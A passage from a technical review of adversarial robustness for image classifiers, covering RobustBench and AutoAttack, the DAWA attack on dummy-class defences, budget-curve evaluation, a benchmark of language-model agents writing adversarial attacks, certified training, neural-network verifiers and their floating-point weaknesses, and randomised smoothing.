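An earlier website, RobustML, listed defences and invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks on them. It had no standard attack, and Croce and colleagues report that submissions came too rarely to keep it up to date. Two competitions in 2017 and 2018 attracted many attackers but recorded only the best defences at the deadline.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020, instead runs AutoAttack on every model and treats adaptive attacks as a supplement. It accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions:

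- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. Otherwise a tester needs a method such as BPDA, which requires a suitable approximation for each defence.
- It gives the same output each time for the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also leaves unclear what robust accuracy means when the answer changes between runs.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impractical.

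Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run the test themselves. Each entry shows the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained by any method.

These rules keep out many defences that would look stronger than they are, but they also limit which defences the leaderboard can compare. Nearly every diffusion purifier is ineligible because it adds random noise. The top entries are all forms of adversarial training, partly because adversarial training works and partly because many rival defences are excluded. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but say they prefer reliable figures to an open competition. They plan to relax the rules if someone finds a standard test for the excluded defences.

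AutoAttack is usually hard to improve on within the rules. In 2020 and 2021, the designers of three leading CIFAR-10 models tested them with a stronger combination of attacks, which lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points compared with AutoAttack. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a new attack to evaluate another ordinary adversarially trained network.

k-winners-take-all, however, met the conditions and still misled AutoAttack. Its designers claimed 52.4% and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The hand-made attack of 2020 had brought a similar model almost to zero. Croce and colleagues responded by adding a warning to AutoAttack, which appears when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. This sign of masked gradients tells the tester that the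 defence needs an attack of its own.

### Dummy classes

A fixed suite is most likely to fail on a defence that its creators did not anticipate. In 2024 Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed a network that has a second, dummy output for each label. Training teaches it to assign an unaltered image of a cat to "cat" and an attacked one to the dummy for "cat". Either output counts as the answer "cat".

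This design uses no randomness, optimisation loop or zero gradients, so it appears to satisfy all three of RobustBench's conditions. But standard attacks optimise the wrong objective against it. Suppose the network scores a picture 5 for "cat", 4 for the cat dummy and 2 for "dog". A standard attack tries to raise any other score above that of "cat", and the dummy's score is the easiest to raise. If the scores become 3, 6 and 2, the attack has met its objective, but the answer is still "cat" because the dummy also counts as "cat". To cause an error, an attacker has to raise "dog" above both cat outputs. Asymmetrical adversarial training had misdirected its own designers' attack in much the same way in 2020.

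Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the loss so that it lowers both outputs at once:

α · L(y) + (1 − α) · L(dummy of y), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_dummy))).

L is the cross-entropy loss for the output in brackets, after dividing all the scores by the gap between the top two to avoid rounding errors. The weight α makes the attack focus more on the higher of the two cat outputs. With c = 2, close to the best setting Yu and colleagues found for one model, scores of 5 for cat and 4 for its dummy give α = 0.88. If the dummy moves one point ahead, α falls to 0.12. If c is very large, the attack lowers only the leading output at each step and does worse, presumably because the other output then overtakes it.

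Yu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each adds dummy classes to a different form of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.8% | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART | 80.7% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency | 89.5% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |

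DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result against the PGD version after three steps. Another part of the paper gives somewhat different figures for this version (56.8% under AutoAttack and 26.4% under the longer DAWA attack), but the drop is about as large.

The new figures suggest that dummy classes mostly trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy, although their designers had presented them as a way to escape that trade-off. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.0% under AutoAttack. The PGD version with dummy classes is less than two points better on clean images and about 15 points worse under attack, though the comparison is rough because Mądry and colleagues used a larger network.

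DAWA uses familiar parts, such as momentum, shrinking steps and several targets. Yu and colleagues added an understanding of when this particular defence gives a wrong answer. Running AutoAttack with more computation would not have supplied that understanding.

### Testing every budget at once

RobustBench also fixes the budget. Two models may rank in a different order at another budget, and a designer who knows the official budget can optimise for it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

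They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 steps on the 255-step scale. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 4, 40% at a budget of 8 and 20% at a budget of 10. A single set of attacks therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. FAB, already part of AutoAttack, is a minimum-norm attack, but AutoAttack as a whole reports robust accuracy at only one budget.

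Scionis and colleagues wrote a program that automatically builds ensembles from a pool of seven such attacks. Starting with no attacks, it repeatedly finds the one that would most reduce the gap between the ensemble's results and the pool's best results per additional query (one forward or backward pass), and gives that attack more queries. Testers can choose a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The program used 17 models to build the ensembles, which Scionis and colleagues then tested on 13 others.

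Under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. Under ℓ∞, the largest ensemble did so on 10, though the margins were tiny. On a scale where 100% means matching the best result of the whole pool on every image, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7%, and the ensemble between 99.1% and 99.9%. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between about ten budgets, so differences this small may not mean much. The result also suggests that AutoAttack, after six years, was still close to the best available attacks on the kind of model it was built for.

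The curves matter more for ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. But only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossed above the usual budget, so most of the movement under that norm presumably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

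To rank defences without choosing a budget, they compare the area under each model's curve with the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model on each image. The score still involves arbitrary choices. It depends on which models are in the comparison, and it covers budgets up to the point where every model fails on every image. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change what a person sees.

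The ensembles share AutoAttack's main limitation. Scionis and colleagues score an ensemble by how close it comes to the best attack in their pool, but they can't measure how far that pool falls short of the best possible attack. If every attack in the pool optimized the wrong objective, as standard attacks do against dummy classes, the ensemble could score 100% and still overstate robustness.

### Agents that write attacks

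To design an adaptive attack, somebody has to read the defence and work out what would fool it. A language-model agent might do this automatically, since it can read files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents succeed.

According to the first version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) began their search for defences with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted to the public archive arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe defences. The team discarded papers without code and chose 211 clear and varied defences by hand. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software. They got defences from 46 papers to work. These make up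 51 implementations, because some papers describe several defences and some defences have more than one implementation.

For comparison, the team added 24 defences from a self-study course in which Google researchers had rewritten published defences as clearly as possible. These resemble exercises in a security competition. In both groups, the agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to alter the images within the usual budget. A defence counted as broken if the attack reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

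| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures in the table are from the July 2025 conference version. In the first version, the best agent broke only 21% of the real defences. The two Claude models in the table are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as the other. Success on the tidy code of the exercises is therefore a poor predictor of success on the code researchers publish.

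To show where the agents got stuck, the first version also divides the task into four steps and counts how many of the 51 real defences its best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through at each step.

1. Run the defence on an image and obtain its scores: 31.
2. Make the defence differentiable, so that it has gradients: 22.
3. Use the gradient for a one-step FGSM attack: 13.
4. Extend this to a PGD attack that works: 11.

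The largest group of failures came before any attack began. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written in version 1 of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Later failures had more to do with understanding. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent invented one that added up the pixel values. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents never found the right remedy, even when given the paper that described the defence or a published attack on it.

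The 37% should be compared with a maximum below 100%, because the collection includes a few versions of adversarial training, some of which nobody knows how to break by the team's definition. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its 87.1% clean accuracy. Nobody has established how many of the 51 defences a skilled person could break, so the gap between the agents and human experts is unknown. The definition also misses smaller corrections to a defence's accuracy under attack, such as one from 57% to 44%, that would still change its rank.

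The agents also had some advantages. Other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences, and the models may have seen those attacks in training. Attacks that need no gradients can also break some defences. More importantly, these results describe models from 2024 and 2025. Much of what stopped the agents was ordinary programming, and language models have become much better at it since then. The 2025 figures probably understate what agents can do today, though we can't tell from them by how much.

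### What cheap adaptive attacks would change

Cost is no longer the obstacle to attacking defences with agents. In the first version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, attacking all 51 real defences would cost less than $200. RobustML failed for lack of volunteers, but an agent could do their work whenever a designer submitted a new defence.

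A short program can check the altered images, so nobody would have to trust the agent to accept that it had broken a defence. Reviewers could ask for an agent-written attack before accepting a paper. RobustBench could start admitting randomised defences and purifiers if it also set the number of tries an attacker gets and presented the results as provisional.

An agent's failure to break a defence is no more conclusive than any other failed attack. A designer could also keep modifying a defence until the agent could no longer break it, fitting the defence to that agent much as some designers fitted theirs to PGD.

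Testing with agents would also make some defences look secure only because their code is bad. Every agent tested in the first version would have failed against a defence written in an obsolete library, however weak the defence was. A check from the 2019 list would catch this. The tester removes the protective part of the defence and runs the agent again, and if the agent still fails, the code is what stopped it.

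## Certificates by bounding what a network can output

A certificate proves that an image is safe from every attack within a given budget, which a failed attack cannot do. The proofs described here hold with certainty, while those from randomised smoothing hold only with high probability.

### Why exact verification is hard

The networks that researchers verify consist mostly of ReLU neurons. Each computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If researchers knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the worst change to the image would be easy to find. But changing the image can switch neurons on or off. Thirty neurons that could each be in either state give more than a billion combinations, and a real network may have thousands of such neurons.

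Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind without the running time growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cite this result in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* to explain why verifiers rely on approximations.

A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows why verification is hard. Each of its networks encodes a logic puzzle, in which every variable must be set to true or false so that all the conditions in a list, such as "a or b or not c", hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can detect that this condition has failed by computing max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 when a and b are false and c is true, and 0 otherwise. Other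 neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

Most verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the correct label's margin and certify the image if that bound is above zero. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example, and complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any image has one.

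### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives every value in the network a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. Each range has a centre c and a radius r. For an ℓ∞ budget, the first centres are the pixel values of the image and every radius is ε. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

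where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A negative weight reverses a range but doesn't narrow it, so the radius depends only on the size of the weights. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range:

l = max(0, c′ − r′) and u = max(0, c′ + r′).

The new centre is (u + l)/2 and the new radius is (u − l)/2. All this takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute h = x, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The neurons cancel, so the true output is always 0.1. Interval bounds give each neuron a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1. The output then has centre 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, for a range of −0.1 to 0.3. The lower end would require h₁ to be 0.4 while h₂ is 0.6, which cannot happen because both equal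 x. If this output were the margin, the verifier would fail to certify a safe image.

### Linear bounds and branching

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this mistake by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, h₁ is at least x and h₂ is at most x, so the output is at least x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, which is exact.

ReLU needs an approximation when its input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose the function:

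αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The verifier substitutes these lines for the neurons, working back from the output until only the input is left, and then finds the worst input for the resulting linear formula.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 + max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − x, with x between −1 and 1. The first neuron minus the second always equals x, so the true margin is always 0.1. The verifier replaces the first neuron with its lower line, αx, and the second with its upper line, (1 − x)/2. This gives a lower bound on the margin of −0.4 + (α − 0.5)x, which depends on α.

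| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.9 |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 or 1 | −0.9 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope, α = 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Separate bounds for x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 | 0.1 |

The last row uses branch and bound. The verifier picks a neuron that could be on or off and handles the two cases separately. When x is positive, the first neuron equals x and the second is zero, so no approximation is needed. If the bound for a case is still negative, the verifier splits another neuron. It stops when every case has a positive bound, when it finds a real adversarial example, or when time runs out. Branching makes the method complete, but the number of cases can double with every split.

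The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. It tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent, and its β part accounts for the condition "this neuron is on" when it recalculates the bounds. Ladner and colleagues attribute its speed to running these calculations on graphics processors. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also call an exact solver for mixed integer programs, the approach used by the 2017 verifier that reported error bounds.

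### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every team's verifier on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or adversarial example and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The table shows the top four as Ladner and colleagues report them.

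| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved out of 3,373 | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting a language model. It finished close behind a verifier that researchers had developed over eight years, and gave no wrong answers.

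The 94% solve rate overstates how easy it is to verify image classifiers, because many of the benchmarks use tiny networks for tasks such as aircraft control. On CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 images, after its team had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. The vision transformers in the contest had two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 weights and a perturbation budget of 1/255. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with up to 316 million weights for robustness measured by attacks.

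### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training alone produces networks that are very hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one such network to 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for up to 1,000 seconds each and obtained no certificates. The result was the same for their other four adversarially trained networks, on three datasets.

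Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training loss. For each wrong label i, IBP supplies a lower bound mᵢ on the correct label's margin over it, and the loss treats these bounds as the actual margins:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

In the example with two cancelling neurons, the true margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.64 if there is one wrong label, while the interval bound of −0.1 gives 0.74. Training can lower the loss from the interval bound by increasing the margin or narrowing the interval. Designers usually start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually, because training on the full budget from the start is unstable.

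The IBP loss is never below the true worst-case loss, and the loss that PGD finds is never above it. Since about 2023, the leading methods have combined the two. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum,

(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP,

where α is now the weight on the interval loss. SABR instead runs PGD first and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the image it finds. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network independently.

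Melis and colleagues keep the interval loss but replace the PGD loss with distillation. The new network learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the unaltered image. The table compares their method, AD-CERT, with IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, all using the same small network design. They take the IBP and MTL-IBP results from an earlier benchmark that retrained both with better settings.

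| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, adding PGD to the training loss raised certified accuracy by more than eight points. Attacks can therefore help designers build networks with provable robustness, although PGD dates from 2017. At 8/255, PGD raised clean accuracy but made almost no difference to certified accuracy.

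The balance between the two losses strongly affects accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights on the interval loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Reducing the weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply because the network became too hard to verify.

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that poor settings had distorted comparisons between methods, so they tuned each method automatically with 300 training runs per benchmark. Tuning improved on most published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four of certified accuracy over one published setting. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, SABR gained more than 11 points of clean accuracy and more than six of certified accuracy over an earlier result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all the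 methods performed about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this budget has stalled.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose settings based on results on the test images. When the team used a separate set of images instead, every method did worse on the test images at 2/255. Published certified accuracies are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although the proofs for the tested images remain valid.

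### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with interval bounds. They cite two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues blame the shape of the training loss. CROWN usually bounds a neuron's output from below with a line whose slope is 0 if the negative part of the neuron's input range is longer, and 1 if the positive part is. For a range of −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the neuron's lower bound is 0. For a range of −1 to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. A tiny update to the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

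Mao and colleagues studied trained networks and found that IBP training makes a network's interval bounds tighter, while training with other bounds does not. When the effects of many neurons cancel out, the intervals are wide and the IBP loss is high, so IBP training reduces such cancellation. Tighter bounding methods already account for the cancellation, so training with them discourages it less.

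However, tighter bounds seem to hurt mainly at larger budgets, where more neurons can switch on or off and the linear approximations are cruder. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the output, and normally shifts towards pure intervals as training proceeds. In the results of Kaulen and colleagues, it reached 60.9% certified accuracy at 2/255 after tuning, compared with 56.0% for pure IBP, and it did better when it kept more of the linear bound to the end. At 8/255 the best settings dropped the linear bound almost entirely, and pure IBP was about a point ahead.

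### Lipschitz networks

Instead of following ranges through every layer for each image, a designer can limit how fast the scores change anywhere. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. The correct label's margin over a rival is the difference between two scores. If the list moves by a distance t, the difference between two entries changes by at most √2 × t, which happens when one falls and the other rises by equal amounts. An attack of size d can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2 × L × d, and the answer is safe within a radius of

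margin / (√2 · L).

For example, a margin of 0.4 and L = 1 give a radius of 0.283, or about 72/255. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, with no branching or time limit.

A small value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give L = 1,024, which would reduce the radius in the example to less than a thousandth of a pixel's full range. Designers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this because, like rotations, they never change a vector's length.

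Ordinary training updates destroy orthogonality, and the usual methods of restoring it take so much computation that most of these networks stayed below about 100 million weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the rotations are small, the first few terms of a series approximate them well enough. The errors from this approximation build up slowly, and after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

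LipNeXt also drops convolutions, the small sliding grids of weights that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a grid sliding over a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a grid only shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine the results.

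These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one and two billion weights on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the larger one reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million weights. At a radius of 36/255, a separately trained version reached 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for BRONet, which had 86 million weights and whose training also included generated images. The network for radius 1 correctly labelled only 41.0% of unaltered photographs.

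Larger networks also need more data, as in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 alone, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting. With generated images added to the training data, the 256-million-weight network reached 54.9% at that radius, and one twice as large reached 55.8%.

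### The gap between certified and attack-tested accuracy

The table pairs these works' highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the best results under attack given earlier. The certified results come, in order, from an MTL-IBP network in the verification contest, SortNet, and LipNeXt.

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the certified network | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
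| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | 77.7% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | 75.28% |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | no standard test |

The 77.7% comes from the small network that Amini and colleagues trained at 8/255 and tested at several budgets. The leaderboard does not test at 2/255, where larger networks would probably do better, so the 12-point gap is likely an underestimate. At 8/255 the gap is 35 points. SortNet is a kind of Lipschitz network designed for ℓ∞ changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255.

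The ℓ2 result looks much better because the budget is so small. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets each move by only about 0.65/255. At 108/255, or about 0.42, LipNeXt certifies 55.8%, which is more than 20 points below the leaderboard's average accuracy under attack at the larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Weak verifiers explain little of the gap at 8/255. Melis and colleagues measured 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy for the same AD-CERT network, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

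The low figure reflects the network and its training. The adversarially trained teacher, which had the same design, scored 42.0% under AutoAttack, so certified training lowered the score by about five points. The teacher itself scored 33 points below the best adversarially trained networks, which are far larger and mostly learned from generated images. Certified training has not yet benefited from size in the same way. Among the networks Ladner and colleagues describe, a wider version had 34.6% certified accuracy at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for the standard one.

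At 2/255 the verifier matters more. The standard network had 66.0% certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 6.6% of the images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%. The wider network had only 60.3% certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may be more robust, but nobody can currently prove it. Kaulen and colleagues already spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

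### Attacks on the verifiers

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds a neuron's inputs.

Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to attack verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a trained network and a complete verifier, they efficiently found inputs that violated the robustness the verifier had certified. They also designed networks whose structure and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The second attack matters if a buyer relies on a certificate for a network that somebody else built.

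Jia and Rinard conclude that verifiers must model rounding either accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors can prevent a certificate but never create a false one. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate with a comfortable margin. For example, if rounding can move the margin by at most 0.0001, a proved margin of 0.001 is safe.

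Even when a verifier rounds carefully, its certificate may not hold for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers researchers call sound prove facts about an ideal network with full precision, while the deployed network rounds its own calculations. A certificate for the deployed network must also allow for those rounding errors, under any order of operations the hardware might use. Lipschitz certificates have the same weakness, since a computer can store an orthogonal matrix only approximately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem in small classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers.

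Rounding has also complicated the verification contest. In earlier years, the organisers accepted adversarial examples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could prove an image safe while another found an adversarial example for it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the target by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its example cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software rounds too, so borderline cases remain.

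Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false proofs. These are hard to notice, because a false proof normally comes to light in the contest only if a competing tool finds an adversarial example. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed a benchmark with planted adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding. A verifier that certifies one of those images must be wrong. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output each proof in full, so that a separate program can check it.

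## Certificates by randomised smoothing

Verifiers that bound a network's outputs work only on small networks or on networks designed or trained for verification. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image only slightly changes how likely each noisy copy is, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The size of the majority therefore determines how large a change is guaranteed not to alter the answer.

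Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with certificates, but they proved a smaller radius than was possible. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that the votes alone can justify.

### The theorem

Let f be any classifier, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f is most likely to give to x + z. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p and every other label with probability at most q. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

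R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If only p is known, the safe assumption is that all the other votes go to a single rival, so q = 1 − p and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

To see why this holds with two labels, imagine an opponent who designs f. The opponent must label a share p of the noisy copies of x correctly, but wants as many errors as possible on noisy copies of x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change. The best plan is to make f wrong on the copies that are much likelier to come from x + δ than from x, by an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. With Gaussian noise, this depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of Φ⁻¹(p) standard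 deviations from x. Adding δ moves the image ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, so the correct label's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of about 1.16. At worst, a change of length 1 moves the image two standard deviations closer to the boundary and reduces the correct label's share to 63%. A change of length 1.16 can reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

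Because this worst-case classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone. A real network is probably robust somewhat beyond this radius, but proving that would require information about the network itself.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and choose the most common label.
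2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies because the label chosen in step 1 may have come first partly by chance, and reusing the same copies would then inflate its count. If σ = 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", the lower bound is about 0.99 and the radius about 1.16.

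Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p could be slightly less than 1. The lower bound on p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ, so larger radii require more noise, which makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results mistakenly lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for a classifier with σ = 0.5, whose cap is 1.9. A later comparison pairs that result with a clean accuracy of 44%, which matches their classifier with σ = 1.

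Computing a certificate on one graphics card took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, the 500 ImageNet images in the test would have taken about 15 hours. Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of ImageNet images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

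An attacker can exploit this option to abstain. A change just inside the certified radius may leave the correct label with barely more than half the votes, so a small sample will often be inconclusive and the system will abstain. The certificate guarantees which label would win with unlimited votes, but not that the system will give an answer.

### Classifiers that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any classifier, but one that fails on noisy images will rarely produce a large majority. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about 167 times the radius of 1.16 in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images.

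Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. An obvious attack on a smoothed classifier would raise the average loss over the noisy copies, but Cohen and colleagues had found this ineffective. Salman and colleagues first averaged the correct label's probability over the copies, and then raised the loss of that average:

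−log[(F(x′ + z₁) + … + F(x′ + zₘ)) / m],

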